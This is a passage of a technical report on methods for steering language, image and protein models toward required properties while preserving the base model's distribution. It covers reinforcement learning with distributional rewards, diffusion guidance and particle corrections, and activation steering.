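Kim and colleagues first required 30-token texts from Gemma-2B, a small Google model, to contain the word "amazing". The word appeared in 0.23% of the base model's outputs and 41.6% of outputs from GUARD's trained model. In a second task, using GPT-2, stories with negative openings had to end with a very positive sentence. The pass rate rose from 0.5% to 30.6%.

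Prompting for the required property and rejecting outputs that lacked it, without any training, raised the pass rate but changed the distribution. The filtered model's texts scored 0.032 on a measure of shared five-word sequences, compared with 0.040 for GUARD and 0.156 for the prompted model. The prompted model also tended to use the word "amazing" near the beginning, while the filtered model spread it fairly evenly through the text.

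DPG learns slowly at first if only one draw in 435 passes, so the best version of GUARD still used the prompted model to initialise training. Supervised training on filtered base outputs did worse, because a budget of 800,000 draws yields only about 1,800 usable texts.

GUARD guarantees that every output passes, but it preserves the base ratios among passing outputs only as well as a′ does. Kim and colleagues also tested samplers that converge to the filtered model from the same a′. These took more computation, and the MCMC version converged very slowly.

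### Training toward required averages

Smith and colleagues offer two training methods for distributional constraints, CGM-relax and CGM-reward. Both aim to meet the required averages with the smallest KL divergence from the base model.

CGM-reward first fits the strengths λ on base samples, as described earlier. It then trains the model on the reward λ · φ(y) with a KL penalty (β = 1).

CGM-relax minimises the alternative objective described earlier, the squared distance from the required averages plus a KL penalty, without doing the fit. Sampling noise inflates estimates of the squared distance. If the target is women in half of the stories and a model meets it exactly, a batch of 100 will still rarely contain exactly 50, so the estimate averages 0.0025 instead of zero. CGM-relax estimates this excess as the sample variance divided by the batch size and subtracts it.

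Smith and colleagues compared the methods in simulations where they knew the exact answer. With one constraint, both methods worked for base rates as low as 0.001, although at that rate most batches of 100 began with no examples of the rare outcome. Adding more constraints affected the two methods differently. CGM-reward worked well with fewer than ten constraints, but with more than about 30, the fit for λ usually had no solution because the base samples didn't contain the necessary combinations of features.

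CGM-relax removed most of the error with up to 1,000 constraints. However, its KL divergence from the base model exceeded that of the tilted distribution by an amount that grew in proportion to the number of constraints, so the trained model had changed more than the constraints required. CGM-relax also did better than CGM-reward when CGM-reward received the exact λ, so the failed fit was not CGM-reward's only problem.

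They then applied the methods to three kinds of generative model.

TinyStories-33M is a small language model that writes children's stories. When a prompt introduced a lawyer, the model made the lawyer a woman in only 16% of its stories. Smith and colleagues trained a single model to balance gender within each of eight professions. CGM-relax reduced the imbalance more than five times as much as the method of Khalifa and colleagues, but moved further from the base model. CGM-reward reduced the imbalance slightly more than that method and stayed slightly closer to the base model. Some of the improvement carried over to professions outside the training set, but gender was still not fully balanced in them.

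The image model TarFlow drew lions in about 36% of its wildlife pictures, and a fox or a wolf in under 7%. With equal shares of six animals as the target, CGM-relax reduced the total variation distance to the target from 0.306 to 0.108. But image quality fell. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, rose from 15.9 to 21.9. About 8% of pictures showed animals from outside the wildlife class, and some blended several animals. CGM-reward stayed close to the base model but didn't reduce the imbalance.

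Two protein-design models, Genie2 and ESM3-open, produced too few structures rich in beta strands, one of the common ways a protein chain folds. CGM-relax used 99 constraints to match the mix of structures in natural proteins. It reduced the distance from that mix by a factor of nearly five for Genie2 and two for ESM3-open, but made more of the designs unusable. With 2,500 base samples, CGM-reward could handle only 15 of the constraints, and it reduced the distance by a factor of 2 for Genie2 and 1.6 for ESM3-open. Adding noise to Genie2's sampling also increased variety, but 74% of the designs then failed, over five times the rate with CGM-relax.

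In principle, both methods preserve the distribution within groups, because their ideal solutions are exponential tilts. The blended animals show that training can still damage that distribution. An overall KL figure, such as the one for the stories, doesn't measure how much of the change occurred within each gender.

### Rewarding group shares

In *MaD-RL*, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) combine control over group shares with ordinary reinforcement learning for correctness. Their method, developed at Meta, draws a batch of outputs for each prompt, sorts them into categories and measures each category's share s. Each output's reward then depends on s and the category's target share q. They derive this reward from four divergences. The table gives its value when q is 20%.

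| Divergence reduced | Reward | s = 6.25% | s = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | q − s | 0.14 | −0.30 |
| Forward KL | q/s − 1 | 2.20 | −0.60 |
| Reverse KL | ln(q/s) | 1.16 | −0.92 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ ln((q + s)/(2s)) | 0.37 | −0.18 |

The forward KL reward has the same form as the DPG weight, but uses category shares instead of output probabilities. The squared-distance reward is what CGM-relax uses for its constraints, apart from a factor of 2.

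Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve mathematics problems in five human languages and programming problems in five programming languages. Before this training, the model wrote nearly everything in English or Python. A reward can't make a category more common if it never appears in the samples, so they first fine-tuned the model to use all five languages. They used two target distributions, one that gave each language 20% and another that gave two languages nothing and the other three a third each.

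Training for correctness alone moved the model away from the even mix, toward Chinese on grade-school problems, Spanish on competition problems and Python for programs. Every run of MaD-RL with the uniform target stayed closer to the even mix. Single-try accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than with correctness-only training. Some loss is expected because both targets moved programs away from the languages the model handled best.

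No divergence was best in every case, but squared distance was usually the worst. Forward KL matched the target most closely on a separate task where every category was equally correct. When the reward included correctness, reverse KL was closest in five of six cases, including all three with excluded languages. Reverse KL may have done better there because its reward for an unwanted category can be far more negative than forward KL's, which is always −1.

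A category can still disappear. If all outputs for a prompt fall into one category, they get the same distributional reward, and GRPO cancels it by subtracting the group average. In some runs, a wanted category fell to under 2% of outputs.

The matching reward controls only each category's share of outputs. It treats all outputs in a category alike, so it creates no incentive to change their relative probabilities, but it doesn't correct drift in them. MaD-RL's weak KL penalty (β = 0.04) pulls these probabilities back toward those of the fine-tuned starting model rather than the original model. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that their accuracy figures can't separate a change in the mix of languages from a change in behaviour within each language.

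### Penalising changes among correct outputs only

A different modification preserves the relative probabilities of outputs within one group but lets the group's total probability change. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, note that an ideal reinforcement-learning update with a pass/fail reward multiplies the probabilities of all correct outputs by the same factor. This should keep their relative probabilities the same, but in practice they change.

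Part of their explanation is noise. Each update uses a few random samples, so it shifts the ratios slightly. The next update starts from the shifted ratios, so without a fixed reference these errors accumulate. Huang and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the shape of the entropy function, such noise reduces the model's expected entropy even if the average update is zero. In their tests, entropy still fell when every output received the same reward. When that reward was −1, they observed rare but pronounced drops in entropy, as the theory predicts.

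An ordinary KL penalty provides a fixed reference but also penalises the intended rise in the pass rate. Conditional KL regularisation instead penalises only KL(π⁺ ‖ a⁺), where π⁺ and a⁺ are the current and base models conditioned on a correct output. In the five-output example, the soft version has an ordinary KL divergence of 0.368 nats from the base model but a conditional divergence of zero. The distribution (0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01) has a conditional divergence of 0.64 nats.

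The software computes the penalty as follows:

1. For each correct output in a group, calculate d = ln( π(y)/a(y) ), the change in its log-probability since the start.
2. Subtract the average d of the group's correct outputs.
3. Subtract β times the result from that output's reward, and leave incorrect outputs alone.

If one correct output has become twice as likely and another eight times as likely, their values of d are 0.69 and 2.08. The penalty raises the first output's reward by 0.69β and lowers the second's by the same amount. If both have become eight times as likely, there is no penalty.

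With an ideal model, maximising the pass rate under this penalty leads to the filtered model for every positive β, whereas an ordinary penalty always leaves some failing outputs. Conditional KL preserves the distribution among correct outputs, but it sets no group shares and allows incorrect outputs to change freely. It also gives little protection on hard problems, because the penalty does not apply to groups with fewer than two correct outputs.

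Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on competition mathematics. A conditional penalty with weight 1 preserved the diversity of correct answers about as well as an ordinary penalty with weight 0.3, with higher accuracy. It also achieved better pass@k results on other mathematics tests than an ordinary penalty of similar strength. A model trained without a penalty did best on problems like those in training but collapsed on the hardest set. The protection isn't perfect, since changing the model's weights to favour one output also affects others.

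### Specifying every probability

In calibration fine-tuning, the target distribution for the covered prompts does not depend on the base model. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* describes training on requests such as a single random number from a named distribution, where the correct probability of every answer is known. This removes most of the difficulty of reaching the target, since training doesn't require estimating the normalizing constant Z or finding rare outputs that satisfy a constraint.

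The soft-target version converts the answer probabilities into exact next-token probabilities. Suppose the model should answer 12 with probability 0.3, 15 with probability 0.2 and 20 with probability 0.5, writing one digit per token. The first digit should be 1 or 2 with equal probability, and after a 1 the next digit should be 2 with probability 0.6 and 5 with probability 0.4. Training minimises the forward KL divergence from these probabilities to the model's at each step. The hard-target version draws many answers from the target distribution and uses them as ordinary training text. It needed about ten times as many updates, but the two versions performed similarly with equal numbers of updates.

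The tests covered 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. Training used 24 families of distributions, and testing included 12 others. After training, the typical distance between the models' samples and the requested distribution fell by a factor of two to four. Answers to open requests, such as naming a random city, also became more varied, and the number of first tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability grew by a factor of 10 to 100.

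For the trained prompts, this method sets the probability of every answer, so it doesn't preserve the base model's probability ratios between answers in the same group, and it isn't meant to. On other prompts, the developer wants the base distribution to stay the same, but the training objective has no term that preserves it. After training, the models predicted ordinary text from many fields about as well as before, but some became worse at arithmetic.

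## Diffusion and flow models

A diffusion model generates an image, a molecule or text by removing noise in many small steps. During training, random noise is added to real examples until nothing recognisable remains, and a neural network learns to estimate the original from a noisy version. Generation starts from pure noise and repeatedly uses the network's estimate to produce a slightly less noisy version. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020) showed that reversing the noise requires only the gradient of the log-density of noisy examples, which is the direction in which a noisy sample's probability density increases fastest. The network's estimate of the original also provides this gradient. Flow models are closely related, but they learn a velocity that moves samples from noise to data, usually with no randomness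 after the starting noise.

Diffusion papers call this gradient the score, but in this report "score" still means r(y), which measures how well an output meets the requirement. Computing a(y) for a finished image is difficult, so most steering methods change the gradients instead.

### The exact correction

Let y be a finished output and z a noisy version of it. If we add noise to outputs from the tilted distribution, the density of the noisy versions is

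p_t(z) = a_t(z) × E[ exp(λ r(y)) | z ] / Z,

where a_t is the density of noisy base-model outputs at noise level t. The average E runs over all the finished outputs that the base model might produce from z. Taking logarithms and then gradients removes Z:

∇ ln p_t(z) = ∇ ln a_t(z) + ∇ ln E[ exp(λ r(y)) | z ].

The base model provides the first term. The second term is the exact correction, and the average inside it is the ideal look-ahead function ψ* from sequential Monte Carlo. Computing this average exactly would require finishing each noisy sample in every possible way.

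### Guidance from a single estimate

The usual shortcut is to score only the network's estimate of the finished output. This replaces the correction with ∇ λ r(ŷ), where ŷ is the average of y given z. Yeom-Song, Rissanen and colleagues (2025), in *Softly Constrained Denoisers for Diffusion Models Applied to Partial Differential Equations*, point out that this assumes all the probability is concentrated on ŷ. The approximation is poor when several different outputs are still possible.

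Suppose a model outputs 0 in 90% of cases and 1 in 10%, and the score is the output itself. With e^λ = 81, the tilted distribution gives 1 with probability 90%. If a noisy sample has probability w of finishing at 1, then ŷ = w, a value the model never outputs. The exact correction is the gradient of ln(1 + 80w), and the shortcut is the gradient of 4.39w. At w = 0.1, ln(1 + 80w) rises 8.9 times as fast as w, so the shortcut's correction is about half the exact one. At w = 0.9, ln(1 + 80w) rises only 1.1 times as fast as w, so the shortcut's correction is about four times the exact one.

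If the sampler takes very small steps and adds fresh noise at each one, we can solve this example exactly. The shortcut finishes at 1 with probability

∫₀^0.1 exp(−2λ r(u)) du / ∫₀^1 exp(−2λ r(u)) du.

This depends on the scores assigned to numbers between 0 and 1, which the model never outputs. The table shows three scoring functions that agree at the model's two possible outputs, 0 and 1.

| Score r(y) | Probability of 1, tilted distribution | Probability of 1, shortcut |
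|---|---|---|
| y² | 90% | 32% |
| y | 90% | 58% |
| 2y − y² | 90% | 79% |

A developer can reach 90% by increasing λ if there are only two possible outputs. With more outputs, increasing λ may not restore the right proportions, because two outputs with the same score can have intermediate estimates that score differently.

### Classifier-free guidance

Most text-to-image models use classifier-free guidance, which needs no separate score. The software runs the model with the prompt c and without it, then combines the two gradients:

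γ ∇ ln a_t(z | c) + (1 − γ) ∇ ln a_t(z).

When the guidance scale γ is 1, classifier-free guidance is the same as ordinary generation from the prompt. A larger γ makes images follow the prompt more closely, but often reduces variety and oversaturates colours, according to *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026).

Classifier-free guidance nominally targets a distribution proportional to a(y | c)^γ a(y)^(1−γ), which is a tilt of the prompted model with score ln( a(y | c)/a(y) ) and strength γ − 1. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) explains why guidance does not sample from this target. Guidance raises the noisy densities to powers, but reaching the target would require raising the clean densities to powers before adding noise, which gives different gradients.

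They prove this with normal distributions centred on zero, whose variance is 2 without the prompt and 1 with it. In this case they could calculate the output of DDPM, a standard sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, and DDIM, a deterministic one.

| γ | Variance of nominal target | DDPM | DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

DDPM and DDIM sample the same distribution without guidance, but both produce too narrow a distribution when guidance is added. In the limit of small steps, a guided DDPM step equals an ordinary DDIM step for the prompted model plus a small random step toward a sharper distribution, which uses the power 2γ − 1 instead of γ.

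*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact result for a prompted distribution with two peaks. In one example, the peaks are at −3 and 3, and the unprompted distribution is a single peak at 0, all with standard deviation 1. At γ = 3, the nominal target has peaks at −9 and 9. Under the paper's formula for a deterministic sampler, the positive outputs have a median of about 8.1 and are more spread out than the target's positive peak. The target and the outputs both lie far from the original peaks, which is consistent with the exaggerated features of strongly guided images.

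More generally, they show that guidance concentrates outputs around the output that the sampler produces when the starting noise is exactly zero. This can change the balance between peaks, but only up to a limit. They also observe the exaggeration and some of this concentration in large image models.

### Particle corrections

Sequential Monte Carlo can correct the bias of guidance. The particles are noisy samples, the guided model is the proposal, and the weights work as they do for text. *Multilevel and Sequential Monte Carlo for Training-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2026) shows that the method still has the correct target when it uses random estimates of the look-ahead average, provided they are nonnegative and unbiased.

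*Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026) also uses the weights to estimate how often the base model produces a rare event. Ordinary sampling would need about 10 million outputs to estimate a base rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 10%. The paper's estimate is correct on average for any choice of guidance, although poor guidance makes it noisy. In tests on hot and dry extremes in a climate emulator, with probabilities from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the method was 9 to 1,413 times faster than ordinary sampling.

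With a limited number of particles, a few weights can dominate. In *Interacting Particle Guidance for Sampling Reward-Tilted Generative Priors*, Kalaivanan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting error on a 256-dimensional problem whose tilted distribution they could calculate exactly. They gave each method 256 particles and measured error by sliced Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, averaged over one-dimensional projections.

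| Method | Resampling | Error in the mean | Sliced Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feynman–Kac correctors | none | 7.59 | 0.682 |
| Feynman–Kac correctors | every step | 3.69 | 0.260 |
| DriftLite | every step | 2.48 | 0.182 |
| Interacting particle guidance | not needed | 0.84 | 0.093 |

Feynman–Kac correctors guide the particles and track their weights. Without resampling, the 256 particles were equivalent to only one or two independent samples. Resampling at every step equalised the weights but duplicated particles, so the samples still missed much of the distribution. DriftLite adds another drift term, built from three fixed functions, to keep the weights more even.

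Interacting particle guidance uses the positions of all the particles to calculate a more flexible push that approximately cancels the changes in weight. This requires solving one equation per particle, which adds little computation. The method ignores the small weight changes that remain, so it loses some of the theoretical guarantee. In this test, it was still much closer to the tilted distribution than the methods with the guarantee.

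Even a perfect sampler misses the intended distribution if its score is only a proxy. Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, fit a combination of several cheap scores to a small set of expensive ratings. For a weak tilt, they prove that the KL divergence from the intended distribution to the resulting one is about

½ λ² × (mean squared error of the fitted score),

once the fitted and true scores have the same average. At λ = 1, a typical error of 0.3 costs about 0.045 nats. Better fitting can't remove the part of the error that comes from information missing from all the cheap scores. In their experiments, the fitted combinations brought outputs closer to the intended tilt in text generation and in matching images to text.

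### Fine-tuning and the starting noise

Fine-tuning avoids running many particles for each output. The usual KL penalty depends on the probabilities of finished outputs, which are hard to compute, so developers often penalise the KL divergence over the whole denoising path instead. For a sampler that adds noise at each step, this divergence equals half the squared size of the added steering, suitably scaled and summed over the path. Training then becomes a control problem of raising the final score with as little steering as possible.

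*Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this objective generally has the wrong optimum. The control can change how a sample evolves from its starting noise, but not how often each starting noise occurs. The optimal control therefore tilts the distribution of outputs separately for each starting noise.

Suppose half of all starting noises lead to a passing output 19% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, for a base rate of 10%. With e^λ = 81, the control raises these rates to 95% and 45%, which average 70%, whereas the tilted distribution has a pass rate of 90%. The control also changes the ratios among passing outputs, since those from the first half go from 19 times as common as those from the second to 2.1 times as common. Reaching the tilted distribution with these paths would require drawing 90% of starting noises from the first half.

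The problem is more extreme if the sampler adds no noise after the start. The starting noise then determines the output, so the control problem has no alternative outputs.

The solution is to add so much noise early in the path that the output no longer depends on the starting noise. All starting noises then have the same chance of leading to a passing output, and none needs to become more common. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call this a memoryless noise schedule. For a common type of flow model, with time t running from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished output), the variance of the added noise per unit of time is

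σ(t)² = 2(1 − t)/t.

Under the memoryless schedule, the noise level is infinite at the start of sampling and zero at the end. Fine-tuning provably has to use this schedule if the trained model is to produce the tilted distribution whatever noise schedule is later used for sampling. Developers can therefore return to sampling without added noise after training. The starting noise has the same distribution as before, but the trained velocity leads more of it to high-scoring outputs.

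Adjoint matching trains the model as follows:

1. Generate outputs with the current model and the memoryless schedule.
2. Calculate the gradient of the score at each finished output.
3. Carry this gradient backward through the base model's dynamics, to find how a small change at each earlier step would affect the final score.
4. Train the model so that its departure from the base model at each step matches this gradient, scaled by the noise level.

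In a one-dimensional test, training with the memoryless schedule produced the correct tilted distribution, while training with constant noise did not. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues then trained a text-to-image model on a learned measure of human preference. The table shows scores from a different preference model and how much images for the same prompt differ on average. DRaFT-1, an earlier method, follows the score's gradient and relies on stopping early to stay near the base model.

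| Model | Preference score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| DRaFT-1 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| Adjoint matching, λ = 1,000 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint matching, λ = 12,500 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

Adjoint matching kept more diversity at a similar preference score. A strong tilt should reduce diversity somewhat, so we can't tell from these figures how close the model came to the tilted distribution.

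*Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) notes that the memoryless schedule's very large early noise can weaken the training signal, and that developers must cap the noise and take smaller steps.

Training on selected outputs is another way to avoid the starting-noise problem. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Ul Haque and colleagues, 2025) points out that base-model outputs accepted by rejection sampling already follow the tilted distribution. Ordinary diffusion training on them therefore targets that distribution and requires no KL calculation. Collecting enough accepted outputs is difficult when the tilt is strong.

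Their variant P-GRAFT trains only the early, noisier steps and lets the base model finish. The early steps are easier to learn, but the final score is harder to predict from a partly denoised sample. Since the base model's last steps are not steered, the final distribution generally falls short of the full tilt. In practice, their methods still improved Stable Diffusion 2's score for matching images to prompts by 8.81% in relative terms.

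### Constraints on uncertain attributes

A developer may want to give an attribute a chosen distribution instead of raising a score. Smith and colleagues do this for images and proteins by retraining the model. DualScore, the method in *Score Correction for Generative Models with Probabilistic Constraints*, leaves the base model unchanged and learns a correction to add to its gradients. The correction is meant to produce the output distribution that is closest to the base model's in KL divergence while giving the attribute its chosen distribution, even if the attribute is uncertain for any single output.

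Jeffrey's rule can miss its target when it is applied to an imperfect classifier's labels. Suppose 30% of a model's pictures of scientists show women, and a developer wants to raise this to half. A classifier labels 90% of the pictures of women and 20% of the others as showing women, so 41% of all pictures get the label. If women appeared in half of the pictures, 55% would get it. The developer might therefore apply Jeffrey's rule to the labels, giving labelled pictures more weight until they make up 55% of the total. But women would appear in only 38.5% of the result, because some of the extra weight goes to mislabelled pictures. If the classifier labelled a fresh batch from this distribution, 47% would get the label.

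The minimum-KL solution is instead an exponential tilt:

p(y) ∝ a(y) exp( Σ k(s | y) f(s) ),

where k(s | y) is the probability that output y gets label s, and f(s) is the strength for that label. In the example, the solution shows women in exactly half of the pictures. It also preserves the base ratio between any two pictures with the same label probabilities. For a continuous attribute, f is a whole function, which DualScore represents with a neural network.

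### Constraints that may be wrong

In science, a constraint is often an equation that describes the data only approximately. Yeom-Song and colleagues build such a constraint into a diffusion model while training it from scratch, so the distribution they want to preserve is that of the training data. Their softly constrained denoiser adjusts the network's estimate ŷ to

ŷ + γ σ² ∇ ln l(ŷ),

where σ is the noise level, l is close to 1 when the estimate nearly satisfies the equation, and γ is a factor that the network learns. The training objective stays the same, so the best possible estimate is still the average original given the noisy version. Where the equation is wrong, training can reduce γ or compensate in the original estimate. Adding a penalty for violations to the training objective instead shifts the best estimate away from that average, which Yeom-Song and colleagues prove makes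 the model a worse fit to the data.

One test used points from a circle with its right half flattened into a straight line, while the constraint still described the full circle. The Wasserstein distance from the true distribution was 0.0033 for an ordinary diffusion model, 0.0024 for the soft constraint, 0.0102 for single-estimate guidance and 0.0338 for the penalty. The penalised model produced points only on the curved part.

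In a second test, the models generated pressure and permeability fields for fluid in a porous material, using an equation with the wrong flow rate (7.5 instead of 10). The soft constraint reduced the average violation of the correct equation from 0.157 to 0.113, while the penalty increased it to 0.184. The model with the soft constraint also fitted held-out data almost as well as the ordinary model. Its negative log-likelihood was −15.1 bits per dimension (lower is better), compared with −15.5 for the ordinary model and −3.9 for the penalised model.

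### Diffusion language models

Many diffusion language models start with every token masked. At each step, the model predicts all the missing tokens at once, and the sampler draws each token independently, keeps some of them, and masks the rest again.

In *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo*, Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth (2026) steer a discrete diffusion model toward a graded score. Each particle draws several candidates for the next step and picks one using look-ahead scores. They found an error in a similar published algorithm, which multiplied each weight by the new look-ahead score without dividing by the old one. As a result, the look-ahead scores do not cancel, and the result is biased even with infinitely many particles.

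One test steered a model toward toxic text with four particles and eight candidates per particle. In the base model, 0.3% of outputs were toxic, compared with 2.2% for best-of-N, 25% for ordinary sequential Monte Carlo and 39% for the nested method. A higher rate alone doesn't show that the outputs are closer to the tilted distribution.

Token masking fails to enforce hard constraints in diffusion language models because these models fill several positions at once. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of two-character numbers. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, but choosing each character independently can produce "..".

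The method represents the constraint as a finite automaton. It works backward from the end of the string to calculate the total probability of valid completions from each position and state. It then draws a complete valid string, weighting each token's probability by these totals. The calculation is fast because the model predicts the tokens within a step independently.

The method applies the constraint exactly to the predictions at each step, but its samples may not follow the model's overall distribution conditioned on the constraint. Suppose a model writes 00 and 11 with probability 0.45 each, and 01 and 10 with probability 0.05 each, and the constraint requires the second token to be 1. Filtering the model's outputs by this constraint gives 11 a probability of 90% and 01 a probability of 10%. In the first step, the model predicts each token separately, and 0 and 1 are equally likely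 in both positions. If the software keeps only the first token from this step, that token is 0 half the time. The constraint then forces the second token to be 1, so 01 and 11 each appear 50% of the time. If the software instead keeps only the second token from the first step, the result is correct.

Even the single-step guarantee requires a deterministic automaton, in which each string follows only one path. Otherwise the method favours strings that the automaton accepts along several paths.

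On BFCL-Live, a function-calling benchmark, the method raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model Dream from 63.9% to 71.5% with greedy decoding and from 22.3% to 69.0% with random sampling. Generation took less than 5% longer.

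## Activation steering and effects on unrelated behaviour

Activation steering adds a vector to a model's activations. A vector fixed in advance adds almost no computation, but it's hard to tell from the vector how far the output distribution will move. The vector also usually acts on every prompt, including ones the constraint doesn't apply to. Fine-tuning has a similar problem, because all prompts share the same weights.

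### How activation steering works

A language model passes text through a series of layers. For each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state or activation. Steering adds a vector u to the hidden state h at a chosen layer, and the remaining layers turn h + u into next-token probabilities.

Developers often build the steering vector from pairs of contrasting examples. To make models reason more briefly, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (*Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, 2025) took 50 mathematics questions, each with a wordy and a concise solution, and recorded the hidden state at the end of each solution. The steering vector was the average difference between the two states for each question. Adding a multiple of it at every step shortened one model's solutions to grade-school problems by 67%, with no loss of accuracy.

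*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that the effect of a fixed vector depends on the hidden state and the layers that follow. Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that the same vector can even have opposite effects on different inputs, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts.

### Why a vector's length is a poor measure of change

The simplest case to analyse is pre-logit steering, which changes only the last hidden state. The output layer multiplies this state by a fixed matrix W to get one number per token, called a logit, and gives each token a probability proportional to e^logit. Adding u therefore changes the logits by δ = Wu, and the probability of token i becomes

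p(i) = a(i) exp(δᵢ) / E_a[exp(δ)],

where E_a is the average over the base model's next-token distribution. At a single position, steering is thus an exponential tilt with the logit change as its score. Its KL divergence from the base distribution is

KL(p ‖ a) = E_p[δ] − ln E_a[exp(δ)].

For small δ, the first term is about E_a[δ] + Var_a(δ) and the second is about E_a[δ] + ½ Var_a(δ). Subtracting gives

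KL(p ‖ a) ≈ ½ Var_a(δ).

A penalty on the length of a steering vector would be the same for three vectors of equal length, even if their effects on the output distribution differ. For example, one might raise the logit of a token with probability 0.5 by 0.2, another might do the same for a token with probability 0.001, and the third might raise every logit by 0.2. Their KL divergences from the base distribution would be about 0.005, 0.00002 and 0 nats.

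The formula fails for large steps. If a vector raises the rare token's logit by 10, the formula gives a divergence of 0.05 nats (half the variance), but the token's probability rises from 0.1% to 96% and the true divergence is 6.4 nats.

### MISVO

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* uses half the variance as a penalty in a method called MISVO. In terms of the steering vector, the penalty is ½ uᵀFu, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how sensitive the token probabilities are to each direction of u. For each prompt, MISVO optimises a separate vector uₜ for every token position:

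1. Set all the vectors to zero, draw K outputs and score them. Use these outputs to estimate Fₜ at each position, and keep the estimates throughout.
2. Compare each output's score with the average of the others, and adjust the vectors to make the tokens of better outputs more likely.
3. In the same update, subtract βFₜuₜ, the gradient of the penalty, from the direction of change.
4. Draw K new outputs from the steered model and repeat steps 2 and 3, for N rounds in total.
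5. Return the highest-scoring output from any round.

The penalty's gradient approximates the gradient of the KL divergence over whole outputs. It uses the small-step formula, averages over text from the base model instead of the steered one, and ignores how each token affects the divergence at later positions. For a fixed output length, the combined error shrinks with the square of the steering vectors' size. The approximation isn't guaranteed to be accurate for large vectors.

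Even with an exact penalty, steering vectors generally cannot reach the tilted distribution. The correct change to a token's probability depends on the preceding text, but MISVO uses the same vector at a given position whatever comes before it. In the earlier two-token example, where the tokens must match, the second vector would have to favour 0 after 0 and 1 after 1, but it multiplies the odds of 1 over 0 by the same factor in both cases. The steered model can then pass more often only by making 00 and 11 unequally likely, which changes their base ratio. A vector at an earlier layer can have different effects after different text, but those differences need not match the tilt.

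In the experiments, MISVO, best-of-N and AISP (an earlier pre-logit method) each generated the same number of outputs per prompt. A learned preference model scored the chat answers, and unit tests scored the programs.

| Model | Chat, best-of-N | Chat, AISP | Chat, MISVO | Code, best-of-N | Code, MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 | 70.3% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 | 73.9% | 76.1% |
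| Llama 3 8B | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 | not tested | not tested |

MISVO beat best-of-N in six of seven comparisons and tied in the other. The gains on code were small compared with the variation between runs. On chat, the same preference model guided the search and scored the results, so higher scores may not mean better answers. MISVO took twice as long as best-of-N on the two smaller models and used about three times the memory.

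A further test on 100 chat prompts, using the smallest model, compared vector length with KL divergence.

| Method | Score | Total vector length | KL to base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| Steering with no penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 303.9 |
| Steering with a length penalty | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 |
| Best of 256 | 8.89 | none | not measured |

AISP's vectors were 5.5 times as long as the unpenalised ones, but their KL divergence was only 1.9 times as large. The length penalty kept the model very close to its base distribution, and the model scored lower than best-of-N. A weaker penalty might have done better.

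MISVO is minimally invasive only compared with other steering methods. The KL divergence of best-of-256 is at most 4.5 nats, about a tenth of MISVO's 47.5. MISVO's figure also excludes the final choice of the best output. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the experiment measured MISVO's divergence along text from the base model. Still, these results give a developer who mainly wants to preserve the base distribution little reason to prefer MISVO to best-of-N.

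### Limiting the strength of a fixed vector

Azizi and colleagues choose the multiple of their vector so that the KL divergence at each token stays below a limit ε, which they set to 0.001 nats. If the logits respond almost linearly, the largest safe multiple is

2√ε / s,

where s is the length of the logit change caused by one unit of the vector. A correction reduces this when the response is curved. They estimate s as the median over 50 hidden states, so the guarantee doesn't cover the half of those states that are more sensitive.

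*Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) adjusts the steering strength at each token, trying several strengths and using the largest one that keeps the KL divergence below a threshold. This prevents a large change at any one token, but small changes still accumulate. A limit of 0.01 nats per token allows about 5 nats over 500 tokens.

### Side effects across 67 behaviours

When the constraint doesn't apply to a prompt, the target is the base model's distribution. Adding a steering vector on every prompt generally moves the model away from this target, and it can also change other behaviours on prompts where steering is wanted.

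In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured the side effects of steering in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. They steered about 50 behaviours, such as conciseness and thoroughness, in each model at five strengths on 96 prompts. Another language model then rated every output for 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4.

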